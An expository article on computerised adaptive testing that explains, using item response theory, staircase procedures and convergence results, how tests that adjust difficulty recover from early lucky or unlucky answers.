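# Adaptive testing and early luck: how tests that adjust difficulty recover from a misleading start

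## How an adaptive test works and where early luck enters

In computerised adaptive testing (CAT), a computer re-estimates the test taker's ability after each answer and uses the estimate to pick the next question. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one, so two people who take the same test may see few of the same questions. American licensing exams for nurses, pharmacists and emergency medical technicians work this way, according to Han and Huh's *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*. Researchers have also begun to use the method on AI models.

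Adaptive testing is attractive because it shortens the test. Weiss and Şahin (2024) write in *Computerized Adaptive Testing* that it cuts the number of questions by half or more with no loss of precision. They cite a 616-item psychiatric questionnaire for which scores based on about 30 items per person correlated 0.93 with scores from the full version.

But a short test that chooses questions based on earlier answers may be vulnerable to early luck, a run of answers at the start that is better or worse than expected from the person's ability. If someone guesses the first three answers right, the ability estimate rises sharply and hard questions follow. It is unclear whether the next twenty answers will correct the estimate.

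### The test cycle

In an adaptive test, the computer chooses questions or tasks, called items, from an item bank. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, envisions banks of 200 items or more. Before the test can run, the difficulty of each item must be estimated from other test takers' answers, a step called calibration. *Computer-adaptive Testing Algorithm* (Halkitis, 1993) describes a pharmacology test for nursing students in which the item difficulties came from the paper tests of 4,496 earlier examinees.

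Because there are no answers to go on at first, most programs start with an estimate of average ability and an item of middling difficulty, though a tester who knows something about the candidate can start elsewhere. Halkitis's test opens with a slightly easier item, which an average student has a 62% chance of getting right. Linacre (2000), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, thinks the first item hardly matters for the measurement but may matter a good deal for the candidate's nerves.

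After each answer, the computer marks it and calculates a new provisional estimate, meaning the ability estimate at that point in the test. It then searches the unused items for the one that should be most informative about a person at that level, and presents it. Real exams don't always choose the most informative item, because they also have to cover the syllabus and keep the best items from leaking.

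The loop runs until the test meets its stopping rule, which for some tests is a fixed length. Others stop when the estimate is clearly above or below a pass mark, or when its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) falls below a target. Linacre also recommends a minimum length, often 10 or 20 items, partly because candidates who fail quickly will complain of "a run of bad luck at the start of the test". The final score is the last ability estimate, though Han and Huh describe some programs that use one estimation method while there are few answers and another for the final score.

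### The Rasch model and Fisher information

The arithmetic comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from the person's ability and the properties of the item. The simplest is the Rasch model, which places ability (θ) and item difficulty (b) on one scale:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer. In this model, a question's difficulty is the ability at which P is one half. Both are measured in logits.

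| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of success | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.10 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Fisher information measures how much an item's answer should narrow the ability estimate. For a Rasch item it is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of success, and it peaks at one quarter when the item's difficulty b equals the person's ability θ. If a person is 95% sure to succeed, a success barely changes the estimate. Information adds up over items, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. Thirty perfectly matched items give 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, so the standard error is about 0.37 logits, close to the 0.4 that Halkitis reports for a 30-item test.

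The computer estimates a person's ability by finding the level at which the expected number of correct answers, on the items it gave, equals the number the person got right. This is the maximum likelihood estimate for the Rasch model, in the form given by Chang and Ying (2009) in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*. If every answer so far is correct, no finite ability satisfies the equation, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better.

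Many programs use a prior, a distribution of ability that the tester assumes before the first answer. Halkitis uses a simple version in which every student begins with two dummy answers at average difficulty, one right and one wrong. The stated purpose is to keep "early nervousness or luck from distorting the test".

Suppose a person's true ability is 0, the two dummy answers stay at difficulty 0, and each new item matches the current estimate. The first item has difficulty 0, and the person gets it right. That makes two right out of three at difficulty 0, so P must be two thirds and the estimate is 0.69. The second item has difficulty 0.69. The person is lucky again and gets it right, which raises the estimate to 1.29. The third item therefore has difficulty 1.29, and this person's real chance of getting it right is only 22%. A wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.82.

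Richer models add further properties of the item. The 2PL model multiplies θ − b by a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Information becomes a² × P × (1 − P), so a highly discriminating item tells a great deal about people near its difficulty and next to nothing about people far from it. The 3PL model adds a guessing parameter, c, the chance that someone of very low ability gets the item right:

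P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With four answer options, the guessing parameter c might be around 0.25. A person three logits below an item then has about a 29% chance of answering correctly (with a = 1), compared with 5% under the Rasch model, so lucky answers to hard multiple-choice questions are not unusual. A 4PL model, the least used of these, also allows for careless errors by able people.

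### Staircases and model-based tests

A staircase doesn't need most of this apparatus. It moves the difficulty up or down by a set step after each answer, and in principle a person can run one with a printed list of items. Its weak point is the step size, because small constant steps are slow to reach a very able candidate's level. Large first steps that shrink later get there sooner, but they make the first answer count for a lot.

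In the 1970s, Maruhnich described a serious flaw in a six-stage test with shrinking steps in *The Quadaflex Testing Format as a Paper and Pencil Application*. A weak student who guessed the first item correctly could never get back to items below median difficulty. This happens whenever the later steps add up to less than the first, as they do if each step is half the one before.

*Practical adaptive testing* (Wright, 1988) proposes changing the difficulty by 2/n logits after the nth answer: 2, then 1, then 0.67, then 0.5. A lucky first answer raises the difficulty by 2 logits, and three wrong answers in a row then lower it by 2.17, which more than cancels the rise. Whether a staircase can undo a bad start therefore depends on its sequence of step sizes.

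Shrinking steps came into testing from statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, gave a general procedure for converging on the input at which a noisy response reaches a chosen average. Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service saw that a test taker's answers are such a response. Lord (1969), in *Robbins-Munro Procedures for Tailored Testing*, evaluated the idea in a research report, and a journal article followed in 1971. Chang and Ying credit that article with the original concept of adaptive testing. Weiss credits Alfred Binet, whose 1905 intelligence test had an examiner move up and down through blocks of items until the child got a whole block right at one end and failed a whole block at the other. Binet plainly used the practice before Lord gave it a rule that mathematicians could analyse.

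Roger Owen's *A Bayesian Approach to Tailored Testing* (1969) started from a normal prior for ability and allowed for guessing. The published version is *A Bayesian Sequential Procedure for Quantal Response* (Owen, 1975). Because computers were slow, the procedure treated the distribution of ability as normal again after each answer. As a result, the same answers to the same items could give a different score if the items came in a different order. Modern methods avoid this.

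Model-based CAT, the kind in general use now, recomputes the estimate from all the answers and the difficulty of every item, so the size of each move depends on the evidence so far rather than on a fixed schedule. Chang and Ying cite simulations from 1985 in which this approach was more efficient than the Robbins-Monro steps for tests of moderate length. Wright's procedure combines the two approaches by picking items by staircase and scoring them with the Rasch model.

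### Why percentage correct cannot be the score

If the computer keeps choosing items near each person's level, everyone will get about half of them right. In one of the response records that Weiss prints, the examinee answered 15 of the last 28 items correctly, or 54%. The share varies (another of Weiss's examinees got 27 out of 40), but it tends to be close enough to half that the raw percentage is nearly useless for comparing people.

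The information about a person's ability comes from which items they received. In Wright's scoring formula, the score is the average difficulty of the items plus the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If two people each get 10 out of 20 right, the logarithm is zero, so each person's score equals the average difficulty of their items. If one person's items averaged −1 logit and the other's averaged +1.5, their scores are −1 and +1.5, each with a standard error of 0.45.

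Percentage scoring would also reward candidates for deliberately failing the first items. *CAT and Test-Wiseness* (1998) describes candidates who do this to get easy items from then on and finish with an artificially high success rate.

### Two distortions

Early luck can do damage in two places, one of which is the score itself. A lucky answer counts as correct, just as it would on a paper test. In a 40-item Rasch test with well-matched items, changing one wrong answer to a right one raises the ability estimate by about 0.1 logits if the items stay the same, whether the lucky answer came first or last.

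Early luck also enters through the choice of later items. On a paper test, question 12 is the same however the person answered question 1. In an adaptive test, a lucky start leads to later items that are too hard for the person, and an unlucky start leads to items that are too easy.

The information lost when an item's difficulty doesn't match a person's ability depends on the item. Under the Rasch model, an item one logit off target still gives about four fifths of the maximum information, and an item two logits off gives two fifths. Items with high discrimination lose information faster as the mismatch grows. Han and Huh describe a small bank in which an estimate of 0.5 leads to an item of moderate discrimination (a = 1, b = 0.5), while an estimate of 1.5 leads to a harder item with higher discrimination (a = 2, b = 2). If the person's true ability is 0.5 but luck has raised the estimate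 to 1.5, the test picks the harder item, which gives only about a tenth as much information as the other would have.

One of Weiss's records shows how a test can recover from a misleading start. The examinee got a first item of medium difficulty right. The computer then presented the hardest item in the bank to force a wrong answer, which would have allowed a finite estimate, but the examinee got that right too. The provisional estimate was then a placeholder of 4.00, on a scale where 0 is average and most people fall between −2 and 2. A run of mostly wrong answers brought it down to 0.36 by item 8, which was too low, and it climbed back to 1.55 by item 13. After 40 items it was again 1.55, with a standard error of 0.22. By Weiss's account, the items from the ninth onward all suited this examinee, so the misleading start used up about eight items. But this is a single record, and nobody knows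 the examinee's true ability.

Specialists describe the danger differently. Gao, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, warn that guesses and slips can lead to a series of unsuitable items throughout the test, which they think makes adaptive tests more vulnerable than paper ones. But Weiss holds that adaptive tests "can recover quickly from incorrect starting points", and Linacre writes of the "self-correcting nature of CAT".

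Weiss is referring to a badly chosen first item, and Linacre's phrase refers to errors in the difficulty values, so the reassurance does not automatically extend to early luck. A bad starting point leaves no misleading answers in the record, but a lucky run does, and those answers affect every later estimate. It remains an open question whether a test that early luck has sent to the wrong items returns to the right ones, and how many answers that takes.

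## Why the estimate is pulled back towards the true ability

A lucky streak gets harder to continue on an adaptive test because each correct answer brings a harder item. If the difficulty never changed and a person had an even chance on every item, the probability of five correct answers in a row would be one in 32. If each item is instead 0.5 logits harder than the last, starting at the person's true ability, the chances of success are 50%, 38%, 27%, 18% and 12%, and the probability of five correct answers in a row falls to about one in 900. An unlucky streak also becomes less likely to continue, since each wrong answer brings an easier item.

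Guessing weakens the effect. On four-option questions, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, the streak has a probability of 9.5% at constant difficulty and 2.0% at rising difficulty. Rising difficulty then makes the streak about five times rarer, compared with 28 times rarer without guessing.

Rare streaks still happen. When a lucky streak sends a person to hard items, they will get most of them wrong, and those wrong answers bring the estimate down.

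### The pull on a staircase

The return is easiest to calculate for a staircase with a constant step of s logits. Let x be the error, meaning the number of logits by which the current difficulty exceeds the person's true ability. Under the Rasch model the person succeeds with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(x)). The difficulty rises by s with probability P and falls by s with probability 1 − P, so the average move is:

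s × P − s × (1 − P) = −s × tanh(x/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is zero when the error is zero and approaches 1 as the error grows. The table gives the average move for a step of 0.5.

| Error (logits too high) | Chance of a correct answer | Average move per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% | −0.12 |
| 1 | 27% | −0.23 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.38 |
| 3 | 5% | −0.45 |

When the difficulty is too low, x is negative and the difficulty rises on average by the same amounts as it falls when it is too high. A single answer can still move the difficulty further from the person's ability. For example, when the difficulty is 2 logits too high, the person answers correctly 12% of the time, and the error then grows to 2.5 logits.

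If each item moved the estimate by exactly its average amount, an error of 2 logits would fall to 1.0 after three items, 0.6 after five and 0.14 after ten. Once the error is small, each item removes about a quarter of the remaining error.

Experimenters who measure perception use the same calculation to choose their steps. In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) asked truck-driving experts which of two accelerations was stronger. The comparison became easier after a wrong answer and harder after a correct one, and the step after a wrong answer was twice as large. The average change is therefore zero when people answer correctly two thirds of the time, so the difficulty moves towards that level instead of the 50% level.

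### The pull on a maximum likelihood estimate

Maximum likelihood scoring also pulls the estimate back, but the moves get smaller as answers accumulate. When a new item matches the current estimate, the expected score on it is one half, so the answer is half a point better or worse than expected. The estimate then has to move until the expected total has changed by that half point and equals the actual total again.

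How far it moves depends on the total Fisher information, because a small change in ability changes the expected total by the information times that change. With n well-matched Rasch items the information is n/4, and half a point divided by n/4 is 2/n logits. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rule is:

move = (4/n) × (Y − ½)

Under maximum likelihood scoring, the tenth answer moves the estimate by about 0.2 logits and the fortieth by about 0.05. Wright's staircase imitates this with almost no arithmetic by moving the estimate 2/n logits after the nth answer.

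The average move is now −(2/n) × tanh(x/2). If n is treated as continuous, this becomes a differential equation, and its solution is that n × sinh(x/2) stays constant, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. For small errors sinh(x/2) is close to x/2, so doubling the number of answers halves the error. Suppose early luck has left the estimate 2 logits too high after five items:

| Items answered | Approximate remaining error (logits) |
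|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.15 |

These figures are approximate because they replace random answers with their averages and assume that every item, including the first five, gives one quarter, the maximum information for a Rasch item. Real items usually give less, so the steps are usually a little larger than 2/n and recovery is a little faster.

Emerson (1984), in *Observations on a maximum likelihood method of sequential threshold estimation*, simulated an experimenter looking for the level at which a person detects a stimulus half the time, which is mathematically the same problem as finding the difficulty at which a person succeeds half the time. Each of 500 runs began 5 to 10 logits from the truth. The average step was 0.13 logits at the 20th trial, where 2/n would give 0.10, and 0.058 at the 40th, where 2/n would give 0.05. Emerson recommends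 2/(n − 5) for long runs. The opening trials were so far from the truth that they carried almost no information, so about five of them effectively did not count towards n.

Even so, the return can feel slow to the person taking the test. Emerson reports another researcher's complaint that when someone misses an obvious stimulus through a lapse of attention, the estimate jumps to a high level and comes down only gradually, over a series of stimuli that the person detects easily.

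### How fast the steps should shrink

In Robbins and Monro's procedure, the next difficulty is the current one plus aₙ × (Y − ½), where aₙ sets the size of the nth step. They proved that the difficulty converges on the right level from any starting value if the aₙ shrink at a rate that makes their sum infinite but the sum of their squares finite.

If the step sizes have an infinite sum, the remaining steps can always cover the distance back, however bad the start. Steps that halve each time have a finite sum, which is why the weak student in Maruhnich's example could never get back to the easy items. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the random scatter eventually shrinks to zero. Constant steps fail this second condition. Steps proportional to 1/n satisfy both, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches 1.64.

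But a 40-item test includes only part of an infinite sum. With steps of 2/n, items 21 to 40 can together lower the difficulty by at most 1.4 logits. If the difficulty were still 2 logits too high after 20 items, 20 wrong answers in a row would not fully correct it.

The multiplier c matters as much as the 1/n. If the estimate moves by (c/n) × (Y − ½) after item n, a small error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−c/4). Going from 5 items to 40 cuts the error to an eighth if c = 4, but only to about 60% if c = 1, even though those steps satisfy both of Robbins and Monro's conditions.

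If a tester overestimates how sharply success depends on ability, the steps can end up too small. In Emerson's simulations, assuming a slope five times too steep left a small but noticeable bias towards the starting value. Assuming one three times too steep left no apparent bias, though the estimates scattered more. So the multiplier need not be exact, but if it is far off, some of the effect of a bad start can remain.

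Early luck can do more harm when the target success rate is not 50%. In *Efficient Robbins-Monro Procedure for Binary Data*, Joseph (2015) works through a case that targets the level with a 25% chance of a positive response and uses the theoretically recommended steps for long runs. The procedure starts exactly at that level, but one positive response moves it 4 logits away, and it then takes at least 30 negative responses to return.

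The opposite case is a test that aims for 75% success to keep candidates encouraged. One unlucky wrong answer at the start would lower the difficulty by 4 logits, and undoing that would take at least 30 correct answers. With a 50% target, three answers are enough to cancel the first. Joseph's remedy is to aim closer to 50% at the beginning and base the steps on the initial uncertainty, which reduces the 30 responses to five.

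### Forgetting quickly or settling down

A staircase with constant steps recovers from early luck quickly but never settles. If the error is 2 logits after five items, ten more items with steps of 0.5 logits reduce the average error to about 0.14 logits, compared with about 0.77 under maximum likelihood scoring. But the staircase keeps moving half a logit after every answer, and its typical distance from the true ability stays at about 0.75 logits however long the test runs. A maximum likelihood estimate, by contrast, keeps getting more precise.

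Medical statisticians have argued about this trade-off in early cancer trials, where each patient's reaction helps determine the next patient's dose. Some trials use staircases, known in this field as up-and-down or short-memory designs. Others use long-memory designs, which estimate the best dose from all the results so far and give it to the next patient, much as a CAT gives the item that matches its current estimate. According to *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Phase I Designs* (2009), up-and-down designs correct themselves very quickly but keep moving among two to four dose levels, while long-memory designs correct themselves slowly even in small samples. In the simulations reported in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, Oron and Hoff (2012) found that long-memory designs tend to settle early on one dose, which gives the first groups of patients a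 disproportionate influence. They judged up-and-down designs more stable for trials of 10 to 40 patients.

In *A Conversation with Nancy Flournoy* (Rosenberger, 2015), Flournoy, a statistician who developed staircase rules for dose-finding trials, says that unrepresentative early results can even make long-memory designs settle permanently on the wrong dose.

The warning from cancer trials applies only partly to adaptive tests. When a trial estimates the risk at each dose separately, a few unlucky reactions can drive it away from a good dose, and patients on other doses then provide little evidence to correct the mistake. In a Rasch test with accurate difficulties, every item measures the same ability, so answers to items of any difficulty help to correct the estimate. The warning applies more strongly when the difficulties or the model are wrong.

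Lilljebjörn and colleagues, like Wright, used a staircase only to choose what to present, and then fitted a curve to the answers. The loss of efficiency is modest, since under the Rasch model a staircase with steps of 0.5 collects on average about 89% of the maximum information per item once it has reached the right region. The staircase's wandering makes the score seriously inaccurate only if the tester uses its last position as the score.

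### Convergence to the true ability

Chang and Ying proved that, in the maximum likelihood version, the estimate converges to the true ability with probability one as the number of items n grows, and its error approaches a normal distribution with variance 4/n. Their Theorem 1 assumes the Rasch model and a bank with items of every difficulty. In the procedure they analyse, the computer raises the difficulty after correct answers, or lowers it after wrong ones, until the record contains at least one of each. It then recalculates the maximum likelihood estimate after every answer and gives an item of exactly that difficulty.

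A variance of 4/n corresponds to a typical error of 0.32 logits after 40 items. The test would have had the same variance if every item had matched the person's ability from the start, so the effect of the badly matched early items on the variance becomes negligible as n grows. If the item bank is limited, the estimate still converges, but its variance is one divided by the total information from the available items.

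A surprise is the difference between the score on an answer and the answer's true probability of being correct. Even if the computer uses the whole history to choose the next item, the surprise on that item averages zero once it is chosen. A lucky start therefore stays in the sum of surprises, and the proof does not rely on later bad luck to cancel it. The estimate recovers because its error is roughly that sum divided by the total information, and the information grows faster than the sum. Most of Chang and Ying's proof shows that the information keeps growing and that the estimate cannot diverge to infinity.

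The theorem covers an endless test of a person whose ability stays constant, so it guarantees nothing about the estimate at the twentieth item. It also assumes that all items discriminate equally and that there is no guessing. Chang and Ying extend the result to richer models only with restrictions, and they construct a case where convergence fails when discrimination can grow without limit. Unequal discrimination can also cause trouble in ordinary tests. According to Chang and Ying's *To Weight or Not to Weight?* (2008), after a few early failures the usual selection rule tends to give easy, highly discriminating items that do little to move the estimate back.

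### Why the order of the answers drops out

Early answers have no special weight in a maximum likelihood score. If P is the probability that a person of a given ability answers an item correctly, the likelihood of that ability is the product of P for each right answer and 1 − P for each wrong one. The order of the answers doesn't affect this product.

The computer chooses later items based on earlier answers, but it doesn't need to adjust its estimate for this. True ability affects the choice only through the recorded answers, so the probability of choosing a particular item after a particular record is the same for every ability the person might have. That probability therefore cancels when the computer compares one ability with another. Statisticians say that the answers to the unused items are missing at random. Chang and Ying cite two earlier proofs that this holds for adaptive tests,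 so most of the standard theory of maximum likelihood applies.

Under the Rasch model, two people who take the same 20 items and each get 12 right receive the same ability estimate, even if one had six lucky answers at the start and the other had six at the end.

If the score were instead the last difficulty of a staircase with shrinking steps, early answers would count more than later ones. With a step of 2/n logits after the nth answer, the first answer moves the difficulty by 2 logits and the fortieth by 0.05, so the first would count 40 times as much.

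The order can still affect the final estimate indirectly, through the choice of items.

### What a fixed test would do

A fixed test also dilutes early luck. If it has 40 items that all match the person's ability, the person will get 2.5 of the first five right on average. Someone who gets all five right by luck has 2.5 more correct answers than expected. The total information is 10, so if the other 35 answers are average, the estimate ends up about 0.25 logits too high. This error shrinks as 1/n, as it does in an adaptive test, so twice as many items would halve it.

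An adaptive test can end up further from the truth after such a streak. If the first five items rise in steps of 0.5 logits, a person would on average get only 1.45 of them right, so five correct answers are a surplus of 3.55. If the test then switches to maximum likelihood scoring and the remaining answers are average, the estimate after 40 items is still about 0.45 logits too high. The error is larger because the streak consists of harder items, which also makes the streak about 28 times less likely.

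The advantage of an adaptive test is that it suits people of different abilities. A fixed test cannot match everyone, and poorly matched items reduce the effect of luck more slowly. Changing one wrong answer to a right one moves a Rasch estimate by about one divided by the total information. The table compares this effect for three 40-item tests.

| 40-item test | Effect at ability 0 (logits) | Effect at ability 2 (logits) |
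|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all items at difficulty 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Fixed, difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Adaptive, nearly all items well matched | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

For a person with an ability of 2, the evenly spread test would need about 83 items to reduce the effect of a lucky answer as much as 40 well-matched items do.

An adaptive test keeps most of this advantage after a bad start. Suppose early luck makes the first five items of a 40-item adaptive test 2 logits too hard. Each gives 0.105 units of information instead of 0.25, so the test loses about 0.7 of a possible 10 units, which is what about three well-matched items would provide. This raises the standard error from 0.32 to 0.33. On a fixed test that is 2 logits too hard for the person, every item gives only 0.105 units.

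### Ladders that stop after three failures

All these arguments hold only if the test continues after the misleading answers. Some individually administered intelligence tests present items in order of increasing difficulty and end when the person gets three in a row wrong. Someone who misses three in a row through bad luck gets no more items, so no later answers can correct the score.

Wolfe and Linacre (2000), in *How Much Bias in answer till 3 wrong?*, simulated the rule with Rasch items. The items started three logits below the examinee's ability and got harder in equal steps until the examinee failed three in a row. The average bias was negligible, but the effect on individual examinees could be "huge", and they warn against using the rule with items closely spaced in difficulty.

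Close spacing is risky because it makes a run of unlucky failures more likely. With items 0.5 logits apart, a person on this ladder answers six items before reaching one at their own ability, and the chance of three failures in a row among those six is about 2%. With items 0.1 logits apart, the person answers 30 items first, and the chance is about 32%. Adding items therefore makes the measurement worse here, whereas it would improve the measurement in an ordinary adaptive test.

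Hearing researchers dealt with a similar problem by continuing the test past the first wrong answer. In the older method of limits, the tester makes a sound steadily harder to detect or distinguish and stops at the first reversal, when a run of correct answers ends in a wrong one. According to *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, an article about software for hearing tests, Georg von Békésy introduced the simple up-down staircase, which makes the next sound easier after a wrong answer and continues for a set number of reversals.

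## When recovery is slow or fails in theory

Most of the calculations so far used the Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally and nobody guesses. They also assumed that the test had no prior and that the bank had an item at every level of difficulty. Real tests violate these assumptions, and some of these violations make recovery from early luck much slower.

### Discriminating items at the start

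Under the 2PL model, each answer contributes this amount to a running sum, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the sum is zero:

a × (Y − P)

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer therefore counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, a.

Suppose someone gets two of four items right, all at difficulty 0, so the estimate is 0. They then get a fifth item right, also at difficulty 0. Under the Rasch model, the estimate rises to 0.41. If the first four items have a discrimination of 2 and the fifth has 0.5, it rises only to 0.06. If the first four have 0.5 and the fifth has 2, it rises to 1.0. So after highly discriminating items early in a test, less discriminating items can barely move the estimate.

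The usual selection rule tends to produce this order. A well-matched item gives a²/4 units of information, where a is the item's discrimination, so a computer that picks the most informative item each time uses the most discriminating ones first.

Chang and Ying warned about this order in 2008 and used it to explain reports that some people scored much lower on adaptive tests than they would have on paper.

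The differential equation for the Rasch case gives a sense of the size of the effect. If every item has the same discrimination, the equation still holds once the error is multiplied by a. Take a person whose estimate is 2 logits too low after five items:

| Items answered | Remaining error, a = 1 | Remaining error, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

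After 40 items, the standard error is about 0.32 logits with a = 1 and 0.16 with a = 2. The remaining error is about one standard error in the ordinary test but nearly three in the more discriminating one, so the second test's score looks precise but is still wrong. This comparison makes discriminating items look a little worse than they are, because luck is less likely to push the estimate 2 logits off when a test uses them.

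Chang and Ying concluded that the estimate stays too low unless the test is long enough or has a variable length, and that scoring should rely less on the first items. The second conclusion is debatable because, if the 2PL model is right, weighting each answer by the item's discrimination (*a*) is already the most efficient choice, and any further discount on early answers loses information. A discount makes sense if people's early answers are less reliable than their later ones, for instance because they are nervous at the start.

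### A test that never recovers

Chang and Ying show that the estimate can fail to converge to the person's ability when the kth item has a discrimination of k³ (1, 8, 27, 64 and so on). In their example, each item's difficulty equals the current estimate, and the test starts more than 2.64 logits below the person's ability. The person gets a long run of items wrong and then answers every later item correctly. Each correct answer raises the estimate, but the increases shrink so fast that the estimate always stays at least one logit too low.

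The long run of wrong answers makes the proof easier, but a single wrong answer can be enough. In the table, a person with an ability of 2.7 starts at difficulty 0 and gets the first item wrong, which lowers the difficulty by 0.5.

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | none yet |
| 2 | 8 | −0.50 | right | −0.15 |
| 3 | 27 | −0.15 | right | 0.01 |
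| 4 | 64 | 0.01 | right | 0.09 |
| 5 | 125 | 0.09 | right | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.20 | right | 0.21 |

If the correct answers continue forever, the estimate approaches about 0.25, still more than 2.4 logits too low. They are almost certain to continue, because an item with a discrimination of 1,000 that is 2.5 logits too easy is practically impossible to get wrong. The first wrong answer has a probability of about 6%, so this outcome is not very rare.

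A correct answer to such an item also provides almost no new evidence. It shows that the person's ability is above 0.20, which was already clear from the earlier answers, but it cannot distinguish an ability of 0.5 from one of 2.7. The total information at the true ability hardly grows.

Chang and Ying's Theorem 2 rules this out by requiring every discrimination to stay between two fixed positive limits. Under the 2PL model, the ability estimate then converges to the true ability with probability one, provided each item's difficulty is set to the current estimate. Within those limits, the discriminations can follow any pattern, and the computer may even choose them based on earlier answers. If the sum of their squares also grows predictably, the error approaches a normal distribution whose variance is one divided by the total information.

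The reason is visible in the size of the steps. When all the items are well matched, a correct answer raises the estimate by roughly

2 × (discrimination of the new item) / (sum of squared discriminations so far)

If the items' discriminations lie between m and M, the step at the nth item is at least 2m/(nM²). These steps have an infinite sum, so the estimate can always recover, as in Robbins and Monro's procedure. But if M is much larger than m, recovery can take far longer than any real test.

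The lower limit on item discrimination also matters. If the kth item has a discrimination of 1/k, even an endless test yields at most 0.41 units of information, so the standard error never falls below about 1.6 logits.

A reviewer of the paper pointed out that nobody has ever written items with ever-growing discrimination, so the counterexample doesn't arise in real exams. A milder version of the same problem does appear whenever a test uses its most discriminating items while the estimate is still poor. Chang and Ying left open whether the estimate still converges if the discriminations grow without limit but more slowly than √k.

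*Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) proves that the estimate converges under any item selection strategy. This does not contradict the counterexample, because the proof assumes that all item parameters come from a fixed set, so discrimination cannot grow without limit.

### Saving discriminating items for later

Chang and Ying (1999), in *a-stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing*, proposed reversing the usual order. The tester sorts the item bank into layers by discrimination and divides the test into the same number of stages. The stages use the layers in order, from least to most discriminating. Within each stage, the computer picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

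The design protects information, because a discriminating item loses most of its value when the estimate is off:

| Distance between difficulty and ability (logits) | Information, a = 0.5 | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An item with high discrimination (a = 2) gives 93% less information when it is 2 logits off target, while an item with low discrimination (a = 0.5) loses only about a fifth. The low-discrimination item is still not very informative. Using such items first helps mainly because it saves the high-discrimination items until the ability estimate is accurate enough to target them well.

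Early answers also count for less in the final score. In a 40-item test with ten items at each of four discriminations (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), the total information is 18.75 if all the items are well matched. Changing one wrong answer to a right one then moves the final estimate by about 0.03 logits if the item's discrimination is 0.5 and by about 0.11 if it is 2. A lucky answer in the opening stage therefore shifts the final estimate about a quarter as much when the least discriminating items come first as when the most discriminating do. In effect, the design gives early answers the lower weight that Chang and Ying later called for, without changing the scoring formula.

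Chang and Ying's 2009 paper compares the two orders by mean squared error and reports that rising discrimination can be substantially more efficient. Many testers instead want the design because it uses items more evenly. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea explain in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* that the usual rule leaves many items unused, which wastes the money spent on developing them, and overuses others, which test takers may then share.

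According to Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, the a-stratified design can leave too few highly discriminating items in the later stages and so reduce precision. Their modified version takes more items from the more discriminating layers.

It is also unclear how much a better selection rule helps the average person. *A Comparison of Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages* (Chen, Ankenmann and Chang) compared the usual rule with four alternatives, including some that average the information over a range of abilities instead of relying on the current estimate. The alternatives were marginally better early in the test for people with abilities of −3 and −2. In tests of more than ten items, none had an advantage in precision. That is reassuring about typical results, but an average over everyone at a given ability can hide a large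 error for the few who start very badly.

### Why a slip costs more than a lucky guess gains

Guessing makes the effects of good and bad luck unequal. The log-likelihood of a single answer shows why. It is ln P if the answer is correct and ln(1 − P) if it is wrong, and its slope with respect to ability is what the answer contributes to the sum that must reach zero.

Let L = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)), so that the 3PL model becomes P = c + (1 − c) × L. The slope of P is a × (1 − c) × L × (1 − L), and 1 − P equals (1 − c) × (1 − L). The contributions are therefore:

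Correct answer: a × L × (1 − P) / P

Wrong answer: −a × L

Allowing for guessing reduces the reward for a correct answer but does not change the penalty for a wrong one, because the guessing parameter c does not appear in a wrong answer's contribution. The table uses a = 1 and evaluates every contribution at the person's true ability.

| Item | Correct, c = 0 | Correct, c = 0.25 | Wrong, either case |
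|---|---|---|---|
| 3 logits too hard | +0.95 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| 1 logit too hard | +0.73 | +0.33 | −0.27 |
| Well matched | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| 1 logit too easy | +0.27 | +0.18 | −0.73 |
| 3 logits too easy | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.95 |

With c = 0.25, a lucky answer to an item 3 logits too hard adds 0.12, while a slip on an item 3 logits too easy subtracts 0.95, eight times as much. No correct answer can add more than 0.33. This difference is sensible if the model is right, because a person gets the hard item right 29% of the time but gets the easy one wrong less than 4% of the time.

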